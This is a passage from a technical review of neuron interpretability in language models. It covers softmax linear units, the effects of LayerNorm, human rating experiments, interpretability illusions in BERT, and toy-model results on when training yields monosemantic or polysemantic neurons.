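In preliminary experiments, simply replacing GeLU with SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller. A model with 10 billion parameters would do about as well as an ordinary one with 5 to 7 billion. Larger models suffered more. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm between the activation function and the second matrix:

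$$x_{\text{new}} = x + W_{\text{out}}\,\text{LN}\left(\text{SoLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x)\right)$$

This greatly improved performance, and most of their later experiments use this version.

"Softmax Linear Units" compares SoLU models with GeLU models of the same sizes, from one layer and about 10 million parameters to 64 layers and about 50 billion. Because differences in loss are hard to judge, the paper converts them into differences in model size. For example, if a SoLU model with 1 billion parameters reached the loss expected of a GeLU model with 2 billion, its effective size would be 2 times the baseline. The results all fell between 0.95 and 1.05 times the baseline, and the largest model came out at 1.01. In most cases, the difference from the baseline corresponds to a change of about 0.01 in a loss of between 1.6 and 3.

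Tests on seven tasks also showed no general trend in favor of either SoLU or GeLU models, although SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%. The comparison was, if anything, slightly unfair to SoLU, because the SoLU models were trained with the GeLU models' settings, which were not tuned for the new function.

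Elhage and colleagues needed a result this close for practical as well as scientific reasons. The largest language models already cost millions of dollars to train in 2022, and the researchers doubted that companies would pay millions more to get the same performance with more interpretable neurons.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* compares SoLU and GeLU models by *stitching*, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a simple trained map. Joining two SoLU models worked better than joining two GeLU models, and stitching revealed differences between the two kinds of layers that ordinary task scores didn't. This fits the idea that SoLU changes how a model organises its activations without much effect on what it can do, but it doesn't show that the new organisation is easier for people to understand.

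### What the LayerNorm undoes

In SoLU, every coordinate has the same positive denominator. Dividing by it changes only the vector's overall size, which the LayerNorm removes anyway:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(z)) = \text{LN}\left(\frac{z \cdot e^{z}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}\right) = \text{LN}(z \cdot e^{z})$$

Here $z \cdot e^{z}$ is an ordinary elementwise function that multiplies each coordinate by its own exponential. Apart from rounding errors, a model that used it in place of SoLU would behave identically from the LayerNorm onwards, and Elhage and colleagues point out that one could train such a model and switch to SoLU afterwards. The softmax affects the pre-LayerNorm activations that researchers examine, but not the model's output.

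So the shrinking of spread-out features, which was the main reason to expect SoLU to work, doesn't survive. Take a feature that activates two neurons out of four at a modest strength. With a scale of 1 and a shift of 0 in the LayerNorm,

$$(1, 1, 0, 0) \;\xrightarrow{\text{SoLU}}\; (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) \;\xrightarrow{\text{LN}}\; (1, 1, -1, -1)$$

A much stronger input with the same pattern ends up in the same place:

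$$(4, 4, 0, 0) \;\xrightarrow{\text{SoLU}}\; (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) \;\xrightarrow{\text{LN}}\; (1, 1, -1, -1)$$

The next matrix receives the same vector in both cases, but someone looking at the activations before the LayerNorm would see values of 0.37 in the first case and might dismiss them as noise.

A perfectly uniform vector is an exception, because SoLU turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into 0.25 in each entry and subtracting the mean then leaves only zeros. But this rules out only one direction in a layer with thousands of dimensions. A feature spread over half the neurons, or unevenly over all of them, can still keep its full size in the output.

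The superlinearity survives the LayerNorm because the function $z \cdot e^{z}$ grows so fast. It turns 1 into 2.7, 2 into 14.8 and 4 into 218. A neuron with a much larger input than the rest still dominates after the LayerNorm. For the input (4, 1, 0, 0), the result is about (1.73, −0.56, −0.59, −0.59), so the second neuron is only 0.03 above the two neurons with zero input. With GeLU and the same LayerNorm, that gap would be 0.51. If the input to the softmax linear unit is instead (0, 1, 0, 0), the second neuron rises to 1.73.

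A weak activation has little influence when a strong one is present and a great deal when there is none. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the network may use this to maintain two tiers of features. Features in the first tier have their own neurons and dominate the layer whenever they are active. Those in the second tier are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is active. Someone who inspects the activations before the LayerNorm would see the first tier clearly but barely see the second, and could wrongly conclude that they understood the whole layer.

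The 2022 paper's evidence for this is more tentative than later summaries often suggest. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) states that SoLU pushed polysemanticity into other neurons and into the LayerNorm without eliminating it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes many features compressed into neurons with small activations, which the LayerNorm can then amplify. The identity proves that the LayerNorm can restore spread-out features, but whether trained models use it for that purpose is an empirical question.

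### Superposition or easier training

Some of that evidence comes from performance. If networks benefit from superposition, an activation function that suppresses it should make them worse, and a change that allows it again should make them better. SoLU alone reduced performance as much as making the model 30–50% smaller, and adding the LayerNorm recovered nearly all of the loss. Elhage and colleagues called this the first real evidence, though circumstantial, for the superposition hypothesis over its alternatives. An informal look at activations before and after the LayerNorm also supported the hypothesis.

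But they originally added the LayerNorm because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make the model easier to optimise, and it may have done so. Suppose the inputs to a layer of 4,096 neurons are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a reasonable approximation at the start of training. The root-mean-square output is then about 0.65 with GeLU and about 0.0009 with SoLU. With activations some 700 times smaller, an MLP layer adds almost nothing to the residual stream at first, and its output weights receive correspondingly small gradients. The model can eventually compensate by learning larger weights, but a LayerNorm corrects the scale from the first step.

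Normalisation can also be important for training without being essential to the finished model. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* calls LayerNorm crucial for stable training of large language models, yet reports that one can remove the ordinary LayerNorm layers from a trained GPT-2 small with a little more training. Those layers are elsewhere in the block, so the result doesn't transfer directly to SoLU. But it makes it plausible that the extra LayerNorm helped SoLU models for reasons unrelated to the features those models represent.

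The comparison between SoLU and GeLU models can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the GeLU models lacked the extra LayerNorm. The LayerNorm might have improved them too, in which case SoLU would still reduce performance and the normalisation would only be offsetting the loss. A more informative experiment would multiply the output of SoLU by one fixed number instead of normalising it. This would correct the average scale but leave spread-out features as weak relative to aligned ones as before. If performance recovered, there would be little reason to attribute the LayerNorm's benefit to superposition. If it didn't, the case for superposition would be stronger, although the loss might also come from the way SoLU weakens aligned features that occur together.

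Both explanations may also be partly right, and Elhage and colleagues claim only that superposition accounts for at least part of the improvement. Some later work assumes that a network needs some interference. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) puts SoLU followed by a LayerNorm into small image models to reduce unwanted overlaps between features, but argues that suppressing interference completely would leave a network no better than a linear one. This is true at least in the toy model of superposition.

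## What softmax linear units did to neuron interpretability

SoLU was meant to make neurons easier to understand, which is harder to measure than a model's loss. Elhage and colleagues point to the curve detectors in InceptionV1, where researchers needed two papers and seven lines of evidence to study a handful of neurons. Nobody could compare hundreds of neurons across several models that carefully, so Elhage's team settled for measuring whether a person who looks briefly at a neuron can find a plausible explanation for it.

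### The rating experiment

For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron was strongly active. Red shading showed how active the neuron was on each of those tokens. The rater had one to two minutes to look for a common theme, and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase about music.

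The experiment covered models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size, the raters judged 60 random neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the GeLU model. They also judged 60 from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660. The neurons came in random order, with no indication of which model they came from. This mattered because the raters were among the paper's authors; the paper credits the analysis to Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei. The blinding may have been imperfect, since SoLU makes activations sparser and a rater who knew this could sometimes have guessed the model from the shading.

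In the models with up to 40 layers, the raters marked about 35% of the GeLU neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable, or about 21 and 36 out of 60. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance at even one model size, and it appeared at all four, so SoLU almost certainly affected what the raters saw.

At 64 layers, the figures were 33% for GeLU and 42% for SoLU, or about 20 neurons against 25. A difference of five neurons could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. Larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people can't recognise in two minutes, and Elhage and colleagues had that impression of the 64-layer model. Alternatively, something about very deep models or the way they are trained may weaken SoLU's effect.

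The GeLU results are some evidence against the idea that the concepts only became harder to recognise. In that case the GeLU figure would probably have fallen too, but it was about the same at 64 layers as in the smaller models. This isn't conclusive, because the GeLU neurons that pass the test may be mostly simple ones at any model size. Whatever the explanation, SoLU gave a large gain at 12 billion parameters and little or none at 50 billion, which is a bad sign for a method meant for the largest models.

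The 16-layer model with only the LayerNorm scored about halfway between the SoLU and GeLU models. With 60 neurons, that score is hard to distinguish from either model's, but it suggests that the LayerNorm alone accounts for part of the gain. One possible reason is that normalisation creates mild competition between neurons, because a strong neuron weakens the others even without a softmax. In a layer of four GeLU neurons with the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron is 2.31 above the others after a LayerNorm. If the second input rises to 4, the first neuron is only 0.51 above the two neurons with zero input.

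All three raters marked about 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable, but they disagreed about the GeLU neurons. Two marked about 40% of them as interpretable, and the third marked only about 20%. When the raters discussed this after the unblinding, the third seemed to have a higher standard and to be less willing to ignore small activations. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU's advantage may be larger under a stricter definition of interpretability, though they hesitate to infer much from one person.

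The same disagreement can be read less favourably, as a result of how the activations were displayed. The shading showed activations before the LayerNorm, where SoLU makes weak activations much weaker. A rater who objects to small, unrelated activations will therefore find fewer of them in a SoLU model, even if the model still uses them.

### What the neurons responded to

Apart from the ratings, Elhage and colleagues explored the SoLU models informally. They began with the one-layer model, because there a neuron can affect the output in only one way. It adds its column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into *logits*, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. Apart from the effects of LayerNorm, a neuron with activation $a_i$ and output column $w_i$ therefore changes the logits by

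$$a_i\, W_U\, w_i$$

One can compute $W_U w_i$ from the weights alone and use it to check an explanation of a neuron based on looking at texts. One neuron seemed to respond to base64, an encoding that turns arbitrary data into strings of letters and digits and often appears in web addresses. Its output weights raised the logits of random-looking, mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words. So the neuron implements a sensible rule, that base64 text is likely to be followed by more base64. Other neurons in this model responded to text in capitals and to a number followed by a comma, as in "4,096".

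This is better evidence than the top examples alone, because a neuron has the same output weights whether it is strongly or weakly active. If the base64 neuron also helped predict file names, the tokens it promotes would probably include file endings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes such a neuron in a one-layer ReLU model with 512 neurons. This neuron best matched a base64 direction found with a sparse autoencoder, but it also responded to code, HTML labels and parts of URLs, and its output weights mostly promoted non-base64 tokens, such as file endings. The two models differ in more than their activation function, so the comparison doesn't prove that SoLU produced the cleaner neuron.

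In the larger models, early, middle and late layers seemed to do different work. Many early neurons combine tokens into words. The model receives "Trending" as the two tokens "Trend" and "ing", and one neuron responds to "ing" when it completes that word. Other early neurons distinguish between uses of the same token. One neuron responds to "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none of them responds to the English word. Separate neurons also respond to "<" in Python code, chat logs, and HTML or XML.

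Late neurons often do the reverse and split words into tokens. To write "stragglers", the model has to output "st", then "rag", then "glers". A neuron in the last layer responds to "st" and raises the probability of "rag". Another responds to "n" and raises the probability of "app", which helps the model write "nappies". Elhage and colleagues compare such neurons to extra entries in the model's output vocabulary that are available only when they fit the preceding text.

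Neurons in the middle layers responded to more abstract properties. One was active on numbers, in digits or words, only when they counted people. Another seemed to help the model read columns in tables made of plain text characters. Some neurons also appeared to split into more specific ones as models grew. A small model had one neuron for hexadecimal text (numbers written with the digits 0–9 and the letters A–F), while a larger model had separate neurons for particular characters in such text, such as "3".

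These examples are hand-picked, and Elhage and colleagues didn't search the GeLU models in the same way. But they had previously made almost no progress on early-layer neurons in ordinary models despite considerable effort, and they easily understood many early-layer neurons in SoLU models. That is a practical benefit even if each explanation is only partly right.

Outside researchers also used SoLU models. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) describes a method for explaining neurons automatically and tests it on a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. It calls the model an ideal test bed because SoLU models have more neurons that represent a single feature. The rating experiment supports a weaker claim, that SoLU models have more neurons whose *strongest* activations seem to follow a single rule.

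### Before and after the LayerNorm

Elhage and colleagues examined the effect of the extra LayerNorm because the raters saw activations from before it, while the next matrix takes the activations after it as input. They collected texts at many levels of activation, not just the strongest, and compared those from before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, the texts from after the LayerNorm included many more that didn't fit the explanation, especially among those that activated the neuron only slightly.

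One of the researchers then checked a single neuron more carefully. It seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand texts by whether they fitted this explanation, using activations from before the LayerNorm for some and from after it for others. At low activations, unrelated texts were much more common after the LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting was informal and not blinded, which could have biased it, but they found the effect too striking to dismiss.

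The LayerNorm's rescaling could make this effect large. For example, one neuron in a layer of 4,096 might have an input of 12 for a text about left hands and 6 for an unrelated text, while every other neuron has an input of 0. SoLU outputs 11.7 and 0.54 for that neuron, so a rater would barely notice the second, but the LayerNorm (with a scale of 1 and a shift of 0) turns both into about 64. The example is extreme, because no real layer has only one nonzero input.

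The left/right neuron doesn't show whether the network uses these weak activations. The LayerNorm would amplify both meaningless noise and a feature spread over many neurons, and either would look like unrelated texts to the person sorting them. Setting the weak activations to zero and measuring the loss would help distinguish them, because removing noise should barely increase the loss.

### Interpretability illusions

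Researchers had reason to distrust top examples before anyone trained a SoLU model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined BERT, an earlier language model from Google, with more than one dataset. They looked for the sentences that gave the highest value in a chosen coordinate of the 768-number vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence.

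Coordinate 221 seemed easy to explain in any one dataset, but the explanation differed between datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Among Wikipedia sentences, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who had looked at only one of these datasets would have had no reason to doubt the explanation it suggested.

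To find out how common this was, evaluators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Two evaluators judged each set without knowing whether it contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
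| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they weren't specific to the coordinates, because random directions did just as well. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

The coordinates that Bolukbasi and colleagues call neurons are in BERT's residual stream, not in the hidden layer of an MLP, so no elementwise activation function singles them out. This makes the result for random directions less surprising. The 80% and 82% show that people can find a convincing pattern in the top examples for a direction with no special role in the network, but they don't show that MLP neurons are no more interpretable than random directions.

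Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest along any direction are likely to include several from the same cluster, and these will have something in common even if the direction doesn't represent it. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest cluster changes with the dataset. People also differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, and another found 1.6.

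Some patterns were real. The frequency of some words rose or fell steadily along a coordinate in all four datasets, and this happened far more often than expected by chance. But the top ten sentences aren't enough to distinguish such a pattern from a local cluster.

The absolute figures in the SoLU ratings are probably too high, since some of the neurons that passed would have failed if the raters had seen other texts or looked longer. The raters also seldom saw negative examples (texts that fit a proposed rule but leave the neuron inactive), so a neuron that responds to "apple" only in recipes could pass as a neuron for the word in general. The comparison between SoLU and GeLU is more robust because the same raters applied the same rule to both, though it would still mislead if SoLU only made neurons look more interpretable.

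### When clean top examples become the goal

After publication, Elhage and colleagues added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. It relies on a neuron's top examples, which show only whether the neuron is monosemantic when strongly active. They had hoped this would correlate with being monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, at least when someone tries to make the strong activations monosemantic.

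Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on texts about dogs and 9 on texts about cars. Its top 20 snippets contain both, so it fails the 80% rule. If a separate neuron represented cars instead, the top 20 snippets would all be about dogs and the neuron would pass. The same would happen if a different activation function brought the neuron to only 3 on cars and a later operation amplified that 3 when necessary, but the neuron would be as polysemantic as before.

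If researchers only use top examples to describe ordinary networks, there is no particular reason to expect that training has hidden unrelated features, such as the cars, below the top 20. But using top examples to choose between architectures favours any design that moves unrelated features to lower activations, even if it does nothing else. SoLU followed by a LayerNorm can do this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* infers that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition intact.

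Neurons in ordinary networks can also respond to different concepts at different activation levels. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron in an image model that activates most strongly on pictures related to snow and more weakly on dogs. Explanations based on the top images miss the dogs. In the language model GPT-2, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that most of the polysemantic neurons it examined had different average activations for different concepts, with limited overlap. A rater who saw only the top of such a neuron's range would see mainly one of its concepts.

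An obvious remedy is to sample the whole activation range, as Bricken and colleagues did in 2023 when they compared neurons with the directions in a learned dictionary. They describe the focus on top examples as a weakness of their group's earlier work. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) likewise counts a neuron as free of polysemanticity only if the concepts at all its activation levels are related. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) automates the test by giving a language model an explanation and three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the range, and having it rank the texts by activation. An explanation that covers only the top of the range gives little help in ranking the other two texts.

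However, weak activations that don't seem to fit an explanation sometimes reflect the same meaning rather than a second one. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines a learned direction that is active when a model should repeat the word "board", for example after "chalk" in a text that has already mentioned a chalkboard. An automatic check found many weak activations that didn't seem to fit, but inspection showed that some were looser cases of the same pattern, which the check was too simple to recognise.

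Weak activations may also matter less. Bricken and colleagues argue that in their one-layer model, larger activations have larger effects on the output, so interpreting the strong ones correctly matters most. If most of a neuron's total activation comes from one feature, one might reasonably tolerate some confusion near zero. But this argument assumes that the activations a researcher looks at are proportional to those the next layer receives. In a SoLU model, the LayerNorm comes in between, so an activation that looked weak in the raters' display could have been strong by the time it reached the rest of the network.

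## When training yields monosemantic neurons and when it does not

SoLU was an attempt to get monosemantic neurons by changing the activation function. Researchers have also studied the conditions under which training gives a feature its own neuron. They use toy models, where they choose the features themselves and can check how every neuron responds to each one, so they don't have to guess a neuron's meaning from the examples that activate it most.

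### Equal loss, different neurons

The most encouraging results come from Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They made up 512 features. Each is present in one input out of 64 on average, with a random strength between 0 and 1, so a typical input contains about eight. A fixed random matrix $P$ squeezes the list of strengths $f$ into 64 numbers, and a small network has to recover the list:

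$$x = Pf, \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b), \qquad y = W_2\, h, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert f - y \rVert^2$$

The input has fewer dimensions than there are features, but the hidden layer $h$ has 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features.

To score neuron $i$, Jermyn and colleagues presented each feature alone at full strength and compared the neuron's largest activation with the sum of all its activations:

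$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0,\, h_i(F_j))}$$

$F_j$ is the input that contains only feature $j$. A neuron that reaches 0.9 on one feature and 0.1 on another scores 0.9. A neuron counted as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999. This test is much stricter than the one the SoLU raters used, because weak responses to other features count against the neuron.

Networks trained with different learning rates (the step size of training) reached essentially the same loss with very different neurons. At low rates, most neurons were polysemantic, and many of these responded to most of the 512 features. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. So the loss doesn't determine how interpretable the neurons are, at least in this task. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that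 the two kinds of solution are separate minima, because networks rarely drifted from one to the other after the loss levelled off.

Monosemantic neurons also had moderately negative biases, while polysemantic neurons had positive ones. This suggested a way to steer training. Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases near −1, which is so low that no neuron fires at first. ReLU neurons pass back no gradient when they don't fire, so the researchers also shrank the biases slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire and learning could start. They stopped the shrinking for the second half of training so that the final network was a minimum of the original loss.

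Networks initialized this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss as before. A conventional penalty on the sum of the activations produced a similar number of monosemantic neurons, but it changes the objective, and a strong penalty makes the network worse at its task.

### How a negative bias filters interference

Suppose each feature has a direction of length 1 in the 64-dimensional input, and a neuron's incoming weights point along the direction of feature $i$. Its input is then

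$$f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(p_i \cdot p_j)$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the directions. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have a dot product of about 0.125 in either direction. With eight other features present, the sum typically comes to about 0.2, so the neuron gets a small input even when its own feature is absent.

A bias of −0.4 keeps the neuron silent unless its input exceeds 0.4. This cutoff is sensible because feature $i$ is absent from 63 of every 64 inputs, so false readings have many more chances to occur than true ones. By a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed interference, feature $i$ is present in only about 5% of cases where the reading is 0.4, but in about 94% where it is 0.8.

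The trained networks behaved much like this. When Jermyn and colleagues gradually increased the strength of a single feature, its monosemantic neuron began to respond at about 0.4. A ReLU neuron can bend the output line only once, so the output for a feature with one neuron has a cutoff followed by a straight line. Features with two neurons had a second bend at about 0.8, above which the output followed the true strength closely, so the second neuron did not just duplicate the first. In a network whose features were four times rarer, interference was weaker, and the bends moved down to about 0.3 and 0.6.

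Some polysemantic neurons remained even in the cleanest networks. With 64 input dimensions there were exactly 65, whatever the learning rate. With 32 there were 33, and with 128 there were 130. Together they added a small amount to each output, roughly in proportion to the feature's strength. This helps because a weak reading might still come from a real feature, so the best estimate is slightly above zero. The correction is almost linear, and a linear map from 64 inputs can use only 64 independent combinations, which explains why the number of these neurons follows the input dimension. Jermyn and colleagues don't know why it is always slightly higher. The neurons make this correction as a group and for every feature equally, so it would be a mistake to match any one of them to a particular feature.

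### How far the favourable case extends

Monosemantic neurons formed even when the network did not have to list the features separately in its output. In a second task, Jermyn and colleagues made the output another random 64-number mixture of the features, and still obtained roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature.

In a third task, the network had to recover the absolute values of features that could be negative. Here the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, which fits the earlier argument that a layer benefits from alignment when it computes a nonlinear function of each feature. But this task was harder to learn, and starting with negative biases was no longer enough. The biases also had to shrink more slowly. Otherwise they passed through the useful range before the network had learned much.

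The results held when some features were much more frequent than others. They also held for GeLU, with a more carefully chosen starting bias. Jermyn and colleagues tried SoLU too, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results.

Inputs with many features were a greater problem. Monosemantic neurons became less common once the average input contained more than about 16 features, a quarter of the number of input dimensions, and they had almost disappeared by about 128 features.

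Networks that started with negative biases had a lower loss than those that didn't when they had more than 512 neurons, but a slightly higher loss when they had between 256 and 512, at most one for each feature. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that networks become polysemantic because they have too few neurons. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a similar account, in which a limited number of neurons forces a trade-off between features, and features of similar importance are more likely to share a neuron.

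Extra neurons require more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by removing connections at random, but removing even a modest number raised the loss significantly. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) applies the same idea by spreading a fixed number of nonzero weights over more neurons, and reports both less polysemanticity and higher accuracy. The two results come from different tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the extra computation may be less of an obstacle to widening a layer than it seemed in 2022.

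### Neurons that fire one at a time

A year later, Bricken and colleagues reported the opposite experience with language models. Their group had tried several times to train models without superposition by forcing activations to be sparse. In the most extreme version, only one neuron in the layer could be active at a time.

This rules out superposition, because a layer with only one active neuron can't represent a feature as a combination of neurons. Every activation vector lies on an axis, so the features are as basis-aligned as possible. Yet many neurons responded to several unrelated features.

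Sharing a neuron in this way isn't superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, count features as superposed only if a decoder can still recover each one to a given accuracy. If a neuron produces the same output for two features, no decoder can tell them apart.

Bricken and colleagues describe these experiments in a few sentences and give no measurements, so their case depends mostly on an argument about why the result was to be expected. The argument starts from cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and one that gives it 1/3 has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10.

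Suppose the data has four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present in each input, all are equally common, and each is always followed by its own token. The model has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly in a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, it has to divide its prediction among three tokens, so the average loss is

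$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron fires on both A and B, its activation never identifies the exact token but always narrows it to two candidates, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron achieves a lower loss than a monosemantic one, even though this model has no superposition.

### The general rule

The same calculation works for any number of features with any frequencies. Let feature $i$ occur with probability $p_i$, and let the neuron fire on a set $S$ of features with total probability $q$. When the neuron fires, the best prediction for token $i$ is $p_i/q$. These cases contribute

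$$-\sum_{i \in S} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q} = -\sum_{i \in S} p_i \ln p_i + q \ln q$$

The cases where the neuron is silent contribute the same expression with the remaining features and with $1-q$ in place of $q$. Adding the two gives

$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}_{\text{entropy of the features}} - \underbrace{\big(-q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)\big)}_{\text{entropy of the neuron's firing}}$$

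Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. The first term depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second. That term is largest at $q = 1/2$, because a binary output is most informative when both values are equally likely. The best binary neuron therefore fires on half of all inputs, and nothing in the formula rewards it for firing on features that belong together.

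The advantage of polysemantic neurons grows as features become rarer. With 100 equally common features, the entropy of the data is ln 100, or about 4.61. A neuron for a single feature lowers the loss by about 0.06, while one that fires on any of 50 features lowers it by 0.69, about 12 times as much.

### Why squared error is different

Jermyn and colleagues trained their networks on squared error, which has no such preference when features are equally common. Suppose the correct answer is now a list with a 1 for the feature that is present and zeros elsewhere. If the neuron's output narrows the possibilities down to a group of $m$ equally likely features, the best prediction is $1/m$ for each of them, and the error is

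$$\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^2 + (m-1)\cdot\frac{1}{m^2} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}$$

With $n$ features in total, that group comes up in a fraction $m/n$ of inputs, so it contributes $(m-1)/n$ to the average. A binary neuron divides the features into two groups. Their sizes add up to $n$, so the two contributions add up to

$$\frac{n-2}{n} = 1 - \frac{2}{n}$$

This is the same for every split. A neuron for one feature is exactly as good as a neuron for half of them.

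| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 0.82 | 0.50 |

When features occur at unequal frequencies, squared error can favour the monosemantic neuron. Suppose A occurs in 34% of inputs and B, C and D in 22% each. Squared error is 0.44 if the neuron fires on A alone and 0.49 if it fires on A and B. Cross-entropy favours the neuron that fires on A and B, with a loss of 0.68 compared with 0.73 for A alone.

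The two toy results are compatible. In Jermyn's experiments, the monosemantic solution did not increase the loss, and the only difficulty was getting training to reach it. A language model trained on cross-entropy may have a higher loss if its neurons are monosemantic.

Bricken and colleagues note that the sparse autoencoder they fitted to a trained model's activations avoids this problem because it uses squared error. Its units can still be polysemantic, though. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that this happens when features often occur together, because the autoencoder has to keep its error low while using few activations. For example, suppose two features have perpendicular directions and are both present at strength 1. Two separate units need activations that sum to 2, but one unit pointing halfway between the features needs an activation of only 1.41.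 If the features occur together often enough, a penalty on the sum of activations favours the single unit. The four-feature example doesn't show this effect because its features never occur together.

### Testing the premises

The cross-entropy argument assumes that the neuron's output is binary, that there are too few neurons, and that no feature is much more common than the others.

Real neurons aren't binary, but allowing intermediate values makes the problem worse. Number the four features 0 to 3, and suppose the neuron's activation $a$ equals the number of the feature that is present. The model can then give token $t$ the score

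$$10\left(a\,t - \frac{t^2}{2}\right)$$

which is highest when $t = a$. The average loss is only about 0.01, so a single neuron distinguishes all four features almost perfectly, and it responds to three of them. Different activation levels now have different meanings, much as *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found for many polysemantic neurons in GPT-2. This works less well if features vary in strength, because a weak instance of one feature can look like a strong instance of another.

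The argument depends on the layer having fewer neurons than features. If exactly one neuron in a layer fires on each input, the loss is the entropy of the features minus the entropy of which neuron fires. With as many neurons as features, each feature can have its own neuron, which makes the two entropies equal and the loss zero. A low loss then no longer conflicts with monosemantic neurons.

With 100 equally common features and 10 neurons, cross-entropy loss heavily penalizes monosemantic neurons. If each neuron represents ten features, an active neuron always leaves ten candidate features, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. If nine neurons represent one feature each and the tenth represents the other 91, the average loss is 4.10. Squared error is 0.9 in both cases.

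The experiments cause much of this shortage by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. A layer of 512 neurons can then distinguish only 512 cases, whereas allowing two active neurons would give 130,816 possible pairs. The restriction removes superposition but leaves the layer with far fewer states than text requires, so cross-entropy favours neurons that each cover many cases. A milder restriction would leave more states but let superposition back in. This makes the experiments a harsh test of sparse activations, though it's hard to see a level of sparsity that avoids both problems in a layer with fewer neurons than features.

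The rule depends on how often a neuron fires rather than how many features it covers, so the feature frequencies matter. Suppose A is present in half of all inputs and B, C and D in a sixth each. A neuron for A alone gives a loss of 0.55, and adding B raises it to 0.61, so a feature this common gets its own neuron. With ten neurons, one of which fires on each input, a feature only has to be present in about a tenth of inputs to get its own neuron. By this argument, the most common features should get monosemantic neurons, and the many rare ones should share mixed neurons.

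Each feature in the example also predicts a different token. If A and B are instead followed by the same token, a neuron that fires on A and B gives a loss of 0.35, compared with 0.69 for one that fires on A and C. Grouping features that have the same effect on the prediction can therefore lower cross-entropy. Some of these groups, such as several ways of opening a quotation, will make sense to a person, and others will look arbitrary.

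Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't produce *fully* monosemantic language models. The argument supports this for layers with too few neurons. It still allows architecture to make a difference, and a larger share of the neurons in most SoLU models passed the raters' test.

### Collisions at the start of training

A layer can end up with polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) trace some of these polysemantic neurons to chance. Random starting weights can make the same neuron the best match for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both connections.

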